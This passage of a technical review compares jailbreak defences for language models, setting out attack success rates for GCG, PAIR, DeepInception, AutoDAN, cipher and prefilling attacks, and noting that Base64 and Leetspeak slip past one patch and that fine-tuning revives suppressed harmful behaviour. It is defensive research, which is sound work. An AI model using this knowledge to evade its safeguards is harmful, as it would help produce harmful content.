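$$L_{\mathrm{edit}} = -\log P_t(Y_{\mathrm{safe}} \mid X_{\mathrm{harm}})$$

where *P*ₜ is the readout of target layer *t*, *X*_harm is a plain harmful request and *Y*_safe is a written refusal. The training changes the safety layers along with layers 13 to 15, which Zhao and colleagues added because they contribute little to refusal in the original model. Their aim was to involve more of the model in its defence. They chose not to edit the target layers because they thought it impractical to remove all the harmful knowledge there, and expected new attacks to retrieve whatever was left.

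### What happens when the edit moves

Zhao and colleagues tested several choices of which layers to edit in Mistral. The table below gives the ASR of each attack, followed by the MT-Bench score for general usefulness. GPTFuzzer, which the earlier tests did not include, automatically varies jailbreak templates written by people.

| Layers edited | PAIR | DeepInception | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | MT-Bench |
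|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 12.3% | 39.9% | 17.7% | 13.3% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 19.0% | 43.0% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 78.4% | 96.2% | 78.8% | 93.6% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 5.0% | 13.4% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 (LED) | 8.1% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 13.4% | 32.7% | 24.6% | 26.7% | 6.78 |

The single-layer results are the strongest evidence against late edits, because only the location of the edit changes and the differences are far too large to be noise. Early edits likely work better because an edit at layer 4 changes how the model represents the request and 27 later layers then act on that change, while an edit at layer 26 has to turn an answer that is already forming into a refusal.

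The multi-layer results are also evidence against late edits. Editing layers 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 together worked less well against three of the four attacks than editing layer 4 alone. Zhao and colleagues did not report a result for layers 2 to 6 alone, so it isn't clear whether the late edits or the extra early ones did the harm. Editing eight early layers gave the lowest ASR against three attacks but the worst MT-Bench score, which the researchers attribute to the model becoming too sensitive to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Editing layer 13 alone is a reasonable compromise that the paper doesn't discuss. It kept slightly more usefulness than LED, though DeepInception still succeeded 43.0% of the time.

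Layer 26 comes before the last three layers, while Layer-AdvPatcher edits Mistral's layers 29 and 30. The table therefore does not show whether the final layers behave differently.

Choosing early layers isn't enough by itself. Zhao and colleagues also trained Mistral with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it trains only small matrices added to a model's weights. When they applied LoRA to all the layers with the same data, PAIR had an ASR of 34.6%, compared with 8.1% under LED. Applying LoRA only to the safety layers made little difference to any attack except GPTFuzzer. They suggest that LED does better because it trains several late readouts towards refusal, whereas LoRA trains only the final output. Running LED with the final layer as its only target would test this.

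### Can LED's results be compared with the patch's?

LED's success rates look far better than those of Layer-AdvPatcher, which made PAIR attacks on Mistral succeed more often. However, the two sets of tests have very different starting points.

| Model, defence and test | ASR, Zhao and colleagues | ASR, Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none, plain requests | 64.8% | 5.77% |
| Mistral, none, GCG | 100% | 41.35% |
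| Mistral, SafeDecoding, PAIR | 18.6% | 70.83% |
| Mistral, SafeDecoding, DeepInception | 18.5% | 100% |
| Llama-2, none, PAIR | 2.1% | 38.64% |
| Llama-2, none, DeepInception | 8.7% | 62% |

In the SafeDecoding rows, the same defence on a model of the same family blocked most attacks in one set of tests and almost none in the other, so comparing LED's 8.1% with the patch's 75% would mostly measure the difference between the tests. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write attack prompts, while Ouyang and colleagues used the smaller gpt-4o-mini. The versions of Mistral and the ways of judging success may also have differed.

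Even testing LED and Layer-AdvPatcher the same way would not isolate the effect of which layers are edited, because LED trains the model to make refusals more likely, while Layer-AdvPatcher trains it to make harmful answers less likely. The layer comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues describe all fall between layers 27 and 30, so a developer can't use them to judge edits to early or middle layers.

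### Does the same hold for unlearning?

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison with CKU, the method in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*. Like Layer-AdvPatcher, CKU uses gradient ascent on harmful answers. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the two models that Ouyang and colleagues patched.

CKU first decides which weights to protect. It runs the model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers, and scores each feed-forward weight:

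$$I = \lvert W \odot \nabla_W L \rvert$$

Each weight is multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. CKU adds up the scores for each neuron, locks the highest-scoring ones and trains the rest. Locking 80% of the neurons gave the lowest ASR. The loss also has the floor that plain gradient ascent lacks:

$$L = \max(0,\ \lambda + L_{\mathrm{fgt}})$$

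The researchers preferred a λ of 1.5, which stops training when the forgetting term reaches −1.5. If that term is a per-token average, as the useful values of λ suggest, a typical token in a harmful answer then has a probability of about 0.22. This is a mild change compared with driving the probability towards zero.

To find the best layers, Li, Shi and colleagues applied unlearning to the feed-forward weights of about four layers at a time. GCG's success rate first fell and then rose as they moved the edit deeper. Editing layers 8 to 12 preserved general ability best, lowering average accuracy by about 0.15%, and cut GCG's success rate by more than a factor of four. This result makes it harder to explain LED's results as a peculiarity of refusal training. It is also the most direct evidence that Ouyang and colleagues could have found better layers for Llama-2.

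But CKU's advantage over unlearning the whole model is small. On the AdvBench requests, which were also used in training, GCG succeeded 11.54% of the time against the original Llama-2 and 4.23% after CKU. It succeeded 4.42% of the time after Safe Unlearning, which updates all the weights and also trains refusals. The difference between the two methods is one success in 520 requests. On AdvExtent, a separate set with similar subjects, CKU reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 27.10% to 12.71%, and Safe Unlearning reduced it to 13.67%. All these figures come from matching refusal phrases, which can miss harmful answers.

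The choice of neurons may matter less than the researchers suggest. GCG's success rate was 2.16% when they locked neurons at random, compared with 1.20% with the chosen neurons. The AdvExtent percentages are consistent with 417 requests, so this would be nine successes rather than five, a difference well within chance. Random locking reduced average accuracy only slightly, from 57.85 to 57.42, though the paper calls the loss considerable.

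### Feed-forward or attention weights?

The Layer-AdvPatcher patch for Mistral changes attention weights and leaves the feed-forward weights alone. CKU does the opposite. Before choosing layers, Li, Shi and colleagues compared unlearning in all the weights, in everything except the feed-forward weights, and in the feed-forward weights alone. Unlearning in the feed-forward weights alone gave both the lowest ASR and the least damage to general ability.

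Ouyang and colleagues found that editing every weight in a late layer gave the highest ASR, which seems to contradict CKU's result but doesn't necessarily conflict with it. They describe no test of feed-forward weights alone, and the damage they saw might come from gradient ascent without a floor rather than from the type of weight edited. They also edited layers close to the output, which leaves few later layers to correct a large change to the feed-forward weights. Running CKU's three-way comparison at layers 29 and 30 of Mistral would help distinguish these explanations.

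Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, also edit feed-forward weights, but locate them by intervention. Their method detects a harmful answer, picks the token that contributes most to the harm, and switches off the feed-forward output of each layer in turn. The layer whose removal most reduces the token's probability is the main one to edit:

$$\ell^{*} = \underset{\ell}{\arg\max}\ \big(P_{\mathrm{original}}(w) - P_{\mathrm{off}}^{(\ell)}(w)\big)$$

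where *w* is the harmful token. Unlike a toxic score, this measures what a layer does to the output. SafeLLM then calculates a weight change Δ directly instead of training for many steps:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\Delta)K_w - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta K_c \rVert \le \theta\,\lVert K_c \rVert$$

*K*_w holds the inputs that lead the layer to favour the harmful token, *V* holds the outputs it should give instead, and *K*_c holds inputs from harmless text. The parameter θ limits how much the edit may disturb harmless behaviour.

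On jailbreak versions of questions from StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, SafeLLM reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 79.7% to 6.2% on Vicuna, from 84.1% to 7.9% on Llama-2 and from 90.0% to 6.8% on GPT-J, an older open model. The paper claims that SafeLLM has the lowest ASR for every model and attack, but in its own results, Safe Unlearning reached 6.9% on the same Llama-2 test and CKU did slightly better than SafeLLM on one of the Vicuna tests.

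Li, Wu and colleagues also traced 2,000 harmful words through GPT-J's 28 layers. The first two layers contributed disproportionately, and after layer 22 some components began to suppress the words. This is weak evidence for editing early layers, because the calculation has the logit lens's main weakness: it compares early outputs directly with word vectors. The researchers varied the detector and the size of the edit but not its location. SafeLLM therefore shows that feed-forward edits can work well, but it does not show that the same edit would do worse elsewhere.

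### Where do jailbreaks take effect?

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks act mainly on later layers, even though their own defence works best in earlier ones. They took 50 successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts and made two versions of each with as few changes as possible, one that the model refused and one in which the request was harmless. They compared the vectors of the original and the two altered versions at every layer. All three were similar up to about layer 10, after which the harmless version diverged. The refused and successful versions stayed fairly similar until the late layers.

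Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, reached a different conclusion from a much larger sample of 32,507 prompts. They recorded the vector for each prompt's last token at every layer of Vicuna-7B and projected them onto a map. Refused harmful prompts formed a cluster, and jailbreaks from seven attacks fell mostly outside it. The shift began in the low layers and was largest in the low and middle ones. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether to single out low, middle or deep layers, which Gao, Geng and colleagues attribute to samples of about 100 prompts. When they repeated one such analysis with 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts, the clean separation between the two kinds of prompt disappeared.

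Sample size is probably not the only reason the two findings differ. Early layers closely reflect a prompt's wording, and Zhao and colleagues compared prompts with nearly identical wording, so similar early vectors were to be expected. Gao and colleagues found different early vectors, but they compared plain requests with long templates, strange suffixes and pictures made of characters. A difference in the late layers is also expected, because one prompt leads to a refusal and the other to compliance, so the vectors must differ somewhere before the output. Both findings can therefore be correct without identifying the layer where a jailbreak takes effect. A better test would apply the minimal edits of Zhao and colleagues to thousands of prompts and all seven attacks.

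Gao and colleagues also moved the vectors of refused prompts in random directions and measured how far they had to move them before the model began to comply. This distance grew with depth, which the researchers take to mean that low and middle layers are more vulnerable. But the vector is a running sum and usually gets longer from layer to layer, so the same distance is a smaller relative change in a deep layer. Dividing each distance by the typical vector length at that layer would remove this problem.

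Their defence provides more useful evidence. Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) leaves the weights unchanged and limits extreme values in the vectors while the model runs:

$$x' = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta(x-\mu)\big) + \mu$$

where *x* is one entry of a vector and μ is the average for that layer. With α at 2, β at 0.5 and μ at 0, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.49, while a value of 6 becomes 1.99. An automatic search chose where to apply the limit, rewarding both blocked attacks and a small number of layers. It mainly selected low and middle layers, including 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and 2 and 12 in Llama-2.

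ABD blocked an average of 98% of attempts on Llama-2 across four attacks, but only 69.5% on Vicuna-7B. The paper's headline figure is more than 98%.

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Blocked without defence | Blocked with ABD |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4% | 100% |
| PAIR | 30% | 76% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 44% |

The search used a version of GCG to compare settings, which may be why ABD handles GCG so much better than the rest. The chosen layers could also be the best ones for suffix attacks in particular.

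### Finding a behaviour and changing it

The dispute matters less if the place where a behaviour appears is a poor guide to where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with facts instead of jailbreaks. They gave GPT-J prompts such as one asking where a university is located, and added random noise to the name of the subject so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the original vectors at a few layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

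$$\text{tracing effect} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, layer restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

A large tracing effect suggests that the layer carries the fact. For 652 facts, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect at each layer with how well an edit there replaced the fact with a false one. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change. The result was similar when they tried to erase facts, which is closer to unlearning.

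They suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what another contributes. In their tests, edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer tried except the last. This fits well with LED's results, in which jailbreaks are visible in the last layers but an edit at layer 4 can prevent them. The tests covered only short factual prompts and two older models, and refusing a request may work differently from recalling a fact. Still, their tracing method relies on intervention, which makes it stronger than the readout behind the toxic score. If even that method fails to identify the best layer to edit, there is little reason to expect the toxic score to succeed.

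### The best layer depends on the method

Some late edits work. In the DINM experiments on Mistral, editing the last layer produced far more safe answers than editing a middle one, the reverse of LED's result. DINM's appended instruction may have already made a refusal likely, so that the late edit only had to strengthen it. JPU, the unlearning defence by Wang and colleagues, did best when it changed layers from the middle of the model to the end.

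Results from newer defences also conflict on the middle layers. *AnchorRep* (2026), which changes a model's internal representations to resist attacks carried over from other models, reports that late interventions in Mistral left ASR high. An intervention halfway through the model worked, but one at 43–47% of its depth made the model unusable. That range is roughly layers 14 and 15, which LED edits with little loss of usefulness. Whether a layer is a good place to intervene evidently depends on the kind of change.

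*TERM* (2026) shows that intervening at the last layer can block jailbreaks but also make a model refuse harmless requests. The method detects signs of a jailbreak at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and adjusts the model's vectors at the same layer or a later one. With the adjustment at layers 12, 16 or 24, it blocked 94–99% of attacks on average and refused 1.2–11.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which tests whether models refuse safe requests that sound dangerous. At layer 32, the last one, it blocked 96–100% of attacks but refused at least 96.4% of the harmless requests. A developer who compared layers only by attack success rate could have chosen the last layer without noticing these refusals.

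## Does a patch hold against attacks and requests it was not trained on?

The published tests give little reason to expect Layer-AdvPatcher to hold against unfamiliar attacks. Other unlearning defences have done much better, including one that blocked most attacks using harmful requests it was not trained on. But a defence that covers new subjects may still fail when an attacker disguises a request about a subject from its training. A defence that blocks every existing attack may also fail once someone designs an attack specifically to defeat it or retrains the model.

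| What is new to the patch | Tests of Layer-AdvPatcher |
|---|---|
| The request | 104 AdvBench requests kept out of training, 290 HEx-PHI requests |
| The style of attack | GCG, PAIR, DeepInception, Base64, Leetspeak |
| An attack that responds to the patch | Unclear |
| Further training of the patched model | None |

Ouyang and colleagues trained the patch on plain harmful requests, so every jailbreak in their tests was a new style of attack. HEx-PHI is a better test of new requests than AdvBench, because the training data also came from AdvBench. Mistral's harmfulness score fell on HEx-PHI too, though by less than on AdvBench, so at least some of the benefit carried over to a different set of requests.

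It isn't clear from the paper whether the researchers reran GCG and PAIR on the patched model or reused prompts written for the original one. Reusing prompts would make the test easier to pass, because the attacks would not be adapted to the patch. Defences tested on fixed attacks often do worse against adaptive ones.

### Requests in code

Ciphers defeated the patch almost completely, at least by ASR.

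| Model | Cipher | Harmfulness score, without → with patch | ASR, without → with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Base64 | 2.00 → 2.20 | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral | Leetspeak | 2.82 → 2.92 | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-2 | Base64 | 2.42 → 2.20 | 96% → 92% |
| Llama-2 | Leetspeak | 2.84 → 2.76 | 96% → 94% |

The percentages are consistent with tests of 50 prompts, so one improvement on Llama-2 would be two prompts and the other would be one. On Mistral, SafeDecoding had a lower harmfulness score than the patch on Base64 (2.04 for SafeDecoding), and whole-model unlearning had a lower score than the patch on Leetspeak (2.80 for whole-model unlearning), although Ouyang and colleagues write that the patch outperformed the other parameter-editing defences on that model.

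An ASR of 100% also overstates the danger, because with an average score of 2.20, at most 20 of the 50 answers to Base64 prompts could have scored 4 or 5. Many of the others probably contained neither a refusal nor anything harmful, perhaps because a small model misread the encoding. Asking the same model harmless questions in Base64 would show how often it understands them.

The effect of unlearning often depends on the form of the training text, which may help explain these results. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained models to forget facts about 200 well-known people, then asked about the same facts in different ways. Training a model to refuse direct questions lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% for direct questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% for multiple-choice ones. Gradient ascent on ordinary prose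 carried over better to other question formats, but its effect still dropped from 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions to 20% on multiple-choice ones.

Ye and colleagues attribute the second drop to tokens the training did not target. Gradient ascent had made a birth year less likely, but a multiple-choice question lets the model answer with the letter "A" instead. A model that replies in Leetspeak could avoid the patch in the same way, because the forget set contains harmful answers in ordinary spelling. If the model replies in ordinary English, the failure must have another cause, possibly the way the late layers respond to a prompt that looks nothing like the training prompts.

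### The best case for generalisation

The strongest evidence that unlearning can generalise comes from Zhang and colleagues, who developed the whole-model method Safe Unlearning. They trained on a random half of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and tested on the other half. They paired each training request with one harmful answer, written by a model without safety training, and one refusal, written by GPT-4o. The training data also included 1,000 ordinary conversations, but no jailbreak prompts.

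They compared it with ordinary refusal training and two other methods. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains a model to replace its internal vectors for harmful text with a random vector. Circuit Breaker trains the vectors for harmful answers to point in a direction unrelated to their original one. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the 100 unseen requests. The fixed prompts are ten jailbreak templates written by people.

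| Model and defence | Fixed prompts | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 74.2% | 94% | 87% | 73% | 92% |
| Mistral, refusal training | 27.3% | 77% | 84% | 65% | 85% |
| Mistral, RMU | 14.6% | 18% | 23% | 52% | 3% |
| Mistral, Circuit Breaker | 7.4% | 8% | 1% | 19% | 0% |
| Mistral, Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 4% | 5% | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1, none | 67.8% | 91% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
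| Llama-3.1, refusal training | 54.3% | 78% | 68% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1, RMU | 0.5% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1, Circuit Breaker | 3.9% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1, Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 0% |

These effects are large. Refusal training and Safe Unlearning used the same refusals and ordinary conversations, so Safe Unlearning's added term, which makes harmful answers less likely, most likely explains the gap between them. The prefilling results matter especially for jailbreak patches because they show that unlearning can protect more than the opening words of a response.

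Attack success rates changed little when the requests covered new subjects. Against Safe Unlearning on Mistral, GCG succeeded 2% of the time on the requests used in training, and PAIR succeeded 17% of the time. PAIR's rate rose to 26% on unseen requests, but with 100 requests in each test, the difference could be chance. Safe Unlearning also reduced GCG's success rate from 53–65% to at most 5% on three Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

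The figures for the undefended models may be somewhat high because Zhang and colleagues trained those models on the ordinary conversations too. They did this to make the comparison fair, but they acknowledge that it can weaken a model's existing safety training. They judged answers with a classifier that its developers found to be about 94.5% accurate, rather than by phrase matching, which would have been unfair to Circuit Breaker because that defence often produced nonsense.

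Fixed tests can understate a model's vulnerability. On Mistral, the ten templates alone gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.7%, but PAIR reached 26%.

Layer-AdvPatcher and Safe Unlearning both used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, but they measured attack success differently, so their attack success rates can't be compared directly. The small size of Layer-AdvPatcher's patch probably doesn't explain all of its weakness, because RMU and Circuit Breaker also change only some components of the model. Applying the Safe Unlearning loss to layers 29 and 30 alone would show how much of Safe Unlearning's protection a patch to late layers can provide.

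### Why would forgetting one harm affect another?

Zhang and colleagues propose that jailbreak prompts vary much more than the harmful answers they lead to. They plotted the last layer's vectors for plain requests, their jailbreak versions and the answers on a two-dimensional map. The plain requests formed one cluster and the jailbreak versions formed others, which would explain why a model trained to recognise the plain requests misses the disguised ones. Harmful answers to different requests clustered together. These answers often share steps and stock phrases, so making some answers less likely also affects the others.

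The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer. For harmful answers to the unseen requests, Mistral's perplexity was 1.84 without a defence, 1.96 after refusal training and about 763,000 after Safe Unlearning. A perplexity of 1.84 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.54. Refusal training therefore left the harmful answers almost as likely as before once the model had started on them.

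Higher perplexity didn't always mean better protection. On Llama-3.1, Safe Unlearning raised perplexity to about 589,000 and RMU raised it to 34,000, yet PAIR succeeded 15% of the time against Safe Unlearning and 9% against RMU. The same uncensored model wrote the harmful answers for both training and the perplexity test, so some of the increase may reflect that model's style. The attack results avoid this problem because they use the defended model's own answers.

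The map is weaker evidence than the attack results. It compares harmful answers with harmless answers to different questions, so the clusters could partly reflect subject matter. Adding harmless answers on the same subjects would show whether the model groups answers by harm.

Safe Unlearning also seems to depend on context. In one stock opening to a harmful answer, a word's probability fell from 0.230 to less than one in a billion. In a similar opening to an answer about business etiquette, the probability only fell from 0.934 to 0.928. Whether the model suppresses those words must therefore still depend on something in the request. A disguise that hides the harm well enough might restore them, which is another possible reason ciphers succeed.

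### Harms that resist unlearning

If the proposed cause is right, unlearning should also fail on requests whose harmful answers have little in common. Instructions for building a particular weapon tend to repeat the same steps, whereas articles defending a false historical claim can use different arguments. Zhang and colleagues found that many of PAIR's successes were open-ended requests of the second kind. They call this dispersed knowledge, because no small set of answers covers it.

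They then tested Llama-3.1 after Safe Unlearning on 240 requests from AIR-Bench 2024, which has 16 categories of risk drawn from regulations and company policies. GCG exposed two further weaknesses. The first was implicit harm, as when a request to sort people's profiles leads to discrimination without asking for it. The second was disputed harm, where the same information can be acceptable or dangerous depending on the user's purpose. Failures in the disputed cases are hard to interpret, since a model that answers may be following a reasonable policy. The implicit cases are a more serious problem for any patch that detects words of agreement, because a harmful response can open the same way as an ordinary helpful one.

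Sasaki and colleagues report less favourable results for unlearning. They used 20 jailbreak prompts from the Safe Unlearning project, but tested direct unlearning with gradient ascent rather than Safe Unlearning itself. Their four medical models gave no harmful answers to plain requests, but many jailbreaks still worked, as the comparison with SKU showed. On one test set, medical training raised the ASR of one model, OLMo-2-7B, from 29.2% to 45.9%, and unlearning then lowered it only to 42.1%.

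In their map of internal vectors, the jailbreak prompts moved towards ordinary requests and away from the region that unlearning had affected, which may explain the result. Both groups therefore agree that jailbreaks change how a model represents a request, but disagree about whether unlearning the answers is enough to compensate. That may depend partly on the text that the model learns to keep. When the goal was to keep mathematical ability, ASR after direct unlearning was at most 10.7% on the three smaller models. Jailbreak prompts are mostly prose instructions, which resemble medical questions more than mathematical problems, so medical training may have preserved more of the behaviour that the attacks exploit.

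### Do jailbreaks go around the edited weights?

Wang and colleagues, who developed JPU (Jailbreak Path Unlearning), argue that earlier defences fail because they edit the wrong weights. In a model that had already undergone unlearning with Eraser, they identified the weights that mattered most for plain harmful requests and those that mattered most for successful jailbreaks. The two sets overlapped very little in the middle layers. When they traced how information flowed between layers, they found that jailbreaks gradually joined the route taken by plain harmful requests towards the final layers. On this account, a jailbreak reaches a harmful answer through middle-layer weights that unlearning left alone.

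This finding is suggestive, but a long jailbreak prompt would probably activate different middle-layer weights from a short request even if both were harmless. Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates would help separate the template's effect from the attack's. The convergence in the late layers is also a reason to edit them, since one edit there could affect many attacks.

JPU starts from the score for the token "Sure" at the last layer and works backwards through the feed-forward weights:

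$$\mathrm{Flow} = \lvert W\rvert \cdot \lvert A \odot \nabla A\rvert$$

Here *W* is a connection's weight, *A* is the activation (the signal passing through it) and ∇*A* is the slope of the "Sure" score with respect to that activation. A connection scores high if it has a large weight and its signal strongly affects the "Sure" score. JPU subtracts each connection's score on ordinary text from its score on jailbreaks and selects the 5% of connections with the largest differences. For example, a connection that scores 0.8 on jailbreaks and 0.7 on ordinary text ranks below one that scores 0.4 and 0.1.

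This estimates how much each connection influences an affirmative word, so it comes closer to measuring cause than a toxic score does. It is still an approximation based on small changes, and "Sure" is only one way to agree.

The attack data change during training. Wang and colleagues begin with about 200 jailbreak prompts and repeat the following steps:

1. They measure how unlikely the current model is to give a standard refusal to each prompt in a sample.
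2. They discard the prompts that the model already refuses and create variations of the rest.
3. They trace the connections that these prompts use.
4. They train those connections to produce refusals and to move the model's internal vectors towards those of safe answers.

Another term trains the model on ordinary text to preserve its general abilities. That term updates every weight, so JPU isn't a strictly local patch. JPU also makes refusals more likely instead of applying gradient ascent to harmful answers, so despite its name it has much in common with refusal training on jailbreaks.

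The choice of connections does seem to matter. When the researchers selected the same number at random, ASR rose almost to the level of the undefended model. They also limited JPU to different parts of Llama-2 and tested it on three families of attack. ReNeLLM rewrites requests and places them inside other tasks, and Jailbroken is a set of 24 prompts. The last column is a simple average, calculated for this report from their figures.

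| Layers available to JPU | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | Jailbroken | Published average | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 10.51% | 36.67% | 4.17% | 23.05% | 17.1% |
| 11–20 | 1.22% | 24.92% | 15.97% | 13.08% | 14.0% |
| Last four | 3.58% | 17.66% | 18.75% | 10.78% | 13.3% |
| Middle to last | 0.08% | 12.51% | 3.19% | 6.54% | 5.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the last layers matter most and that the middle layers add to the protection. Their averages appear to weight each attack family by its number of prompts, which gives Jailbroken only about 2% of the weight. With equal weights, patching the last four layers works hardly any better than patching layers 11 to 20. Against Jailbroken, patching the last four layers worked worst, and patching the early layers worked nearly as well as the full method. The best place to edit may therefore depend on the attack, and a patch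 chosen for one family could give almost no protection against another.

### How new were the attacks in JPU's tests?

The main test, MIX-JAIL, combines six families of attack in about 70,000 prompts. The table below gives the attack success rate (ASR) for this test and three others. The last test varies the settings that control how the model selects words.

| Model and test | No defence | Safe Unlearning | CKU | JPU |
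|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, MIX-JAIL | 21.15% | 13.45% | 8.15% | 4.44% |
| Llama-2, GCG on AdvBench | 11.54% | 4.42% | 4.23% | 0.58% |
| Llama-2, AutoDAN on AdvExtent | 27.10% | 13.67% | 12.71% | 11.59% |
| Llama-2, varied settings | 19% | 8% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama-3, MIX-JAIL | 16.43% | 15.65% | 14.10% | 12.20% |
| Llama-3, GCG on AdvBench | 9.04% | 3.27% | 2.69% | 0.96% |
| Llama-3, AutoDAN on AdvExtent | 24.46% | 10.79% | 9.83% | 11.15% |
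| Llama-3, varied settings | 17% | 7% | 6% | 4% |

JPU did well against MIX-JAIL on Llama-2, but on Llama-3 about three-quarters of the attacks that had worked before the patch still worked after it. Even the Llama-2 result is weaker evidence of protection against new attacks than its size suggests, because five of the six attack families in MIX-JAIL also supplied training prompts.

| Attack family | Prompts collected for MIX-JAIL | Also in JPU's training? |
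|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | 488 | Yes |
| GPTFuzzer | 481 | Yes |
| ReNeLLM | 475 | Yes |
| Jailbroken | 24 | No |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 9 | Yes |
| CodeChameleon | 4 | Yes |

Jailbroken accounts for 24 of the 1,481 collected prompts, or 1.6%. Wang and colleagues describe the training templates as held out, so the exact templates probably differ, but the harmful requests in both training and testing come from the same list of 50. MIX-JAIL therefore mostly measures protection against new examples of familiar attacks. JPU's ASR on Jailbroken was only 3.19%, but how much JPU lowered it is unknown without a figure for the undefended model.

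The test with varied settings is better evidence of generalisation because it uses a different set of requests and JPU's training included no attack of that kind. The drop from 19% to 1% on Llama-2 is convincing, but the difference between JPU and CKU on Llama-3 is only two percentage points.

Renewing the attack prompts worked better than even a more varied fixed set, but the researchers tested this on CodeChameleon, AutoDAN-Turbo and GPTFuzzer, which were all in the training data. They criticise existing defences for being static and vulnerable to adaptive attacks, yet MIX-JAIL is also a fixed collection. Attacking the finished model with a method that adapts to its replies would test more directly whether they solved this problem.

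The results for Safe Unlearning are hard to reconcile with those its developers reported. Fixed prompts succeeded only 0.8% of the time against their version of Llama-3.1, whereas MIX-JAIL's ASR on Llama-3 barely fell. The tests used different attacks and model versions, and perhaps different judging methods. Wang and colleagues followed CKU's way of calculating ASR, which relied on refusal phrases, while Zhang and colleagues used a classifier. Running both judges on the same answers would be an easy way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

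### Does retraining undo the patch?

Even a defence that blocks every jailbreak prompt may fail after further training. This matters when a developer releases a model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it. Sasaki and colleagues found that their method, Exclusive Unlearning, kept the attack success rate below 1% in the main tests. The rate rose to about 40% after they trained one of the models on 400 ordinary examples from the Alpaca dataset. They concluded that the method suppresses harmful abilities instead of erasing them, and recommended it only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards.

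Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, offer an explanation. They made models forget facts about celebrities and measured how each neuron affected the forgotten answer:

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}$$

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the answer. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means that it works against it. If unlearning erased the fact, the positive values should shrink. With most methods, the negative values grew by much more than the positive ones shrank. The models had apparently gained neurons that held the answer back, while most of those supporting it remained.

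Further training can disturb this balance. Yang and colleagues retrained Llama-3.2-3B on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on others that it had previously got wrong. It then answered 68% correctly if the facts had been unlearned with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU and 18% with NPO. Random guessing would give about 33%, so only the first two figures are good evidence of recovery. Training on 1,000 Alpaca examples restored at most 33% on this model, whichever unlearning method had been used, but 64% on Qwen2.5-3B after gradient ascent. These results show that suppression can be fragile, but not how fragile a jailbreak patch would be, because recalling a celebrity's nationality is very different from complying with a harmful request.

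Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, tested the same idea on jailbreaks. Their method, FDCU, applies two filters to each weight's update:

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{1+\alpha f}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\beta h}\cdot\nabla L_{\mathrm{forget}}$$

Here *f* measures how important the weight is to ordinary text, and *h* is 1 if the weight did not initially support the harmful answer and 0 if it did. The first filter protects general ability, and the second limits how much training can turn idle weights into suppressors. The researchers describe the second filter as a strict ban, but they set β to 20, which still allows about 5% of the update.

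The test combined harmful requests with GCG, AIM and AutoDAN jailbreak prompts and measured how often each model refused before and after retraining. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier method, removes from each update the internal directions that harmful and ordinary text share.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% → 54.8% | 79.6% → 70.7% | 67.4% → 56.9% |
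| Gradient ascent | 79.6% → 57.7% | 86.9% → 78.6% | 84.3% → 62.8% |
| CKU | 87.7% → 81.1% | 93.5% → 80.3% | 88.9% → 79.1% |
| CIR | 90.5% → 89.5% | 93.0% → 91.5% | 88.8% → 87.7% |
| FDCU | 91.0% → 88.6% | 93.9% → 91.7% | 89.1% → 87.9% |

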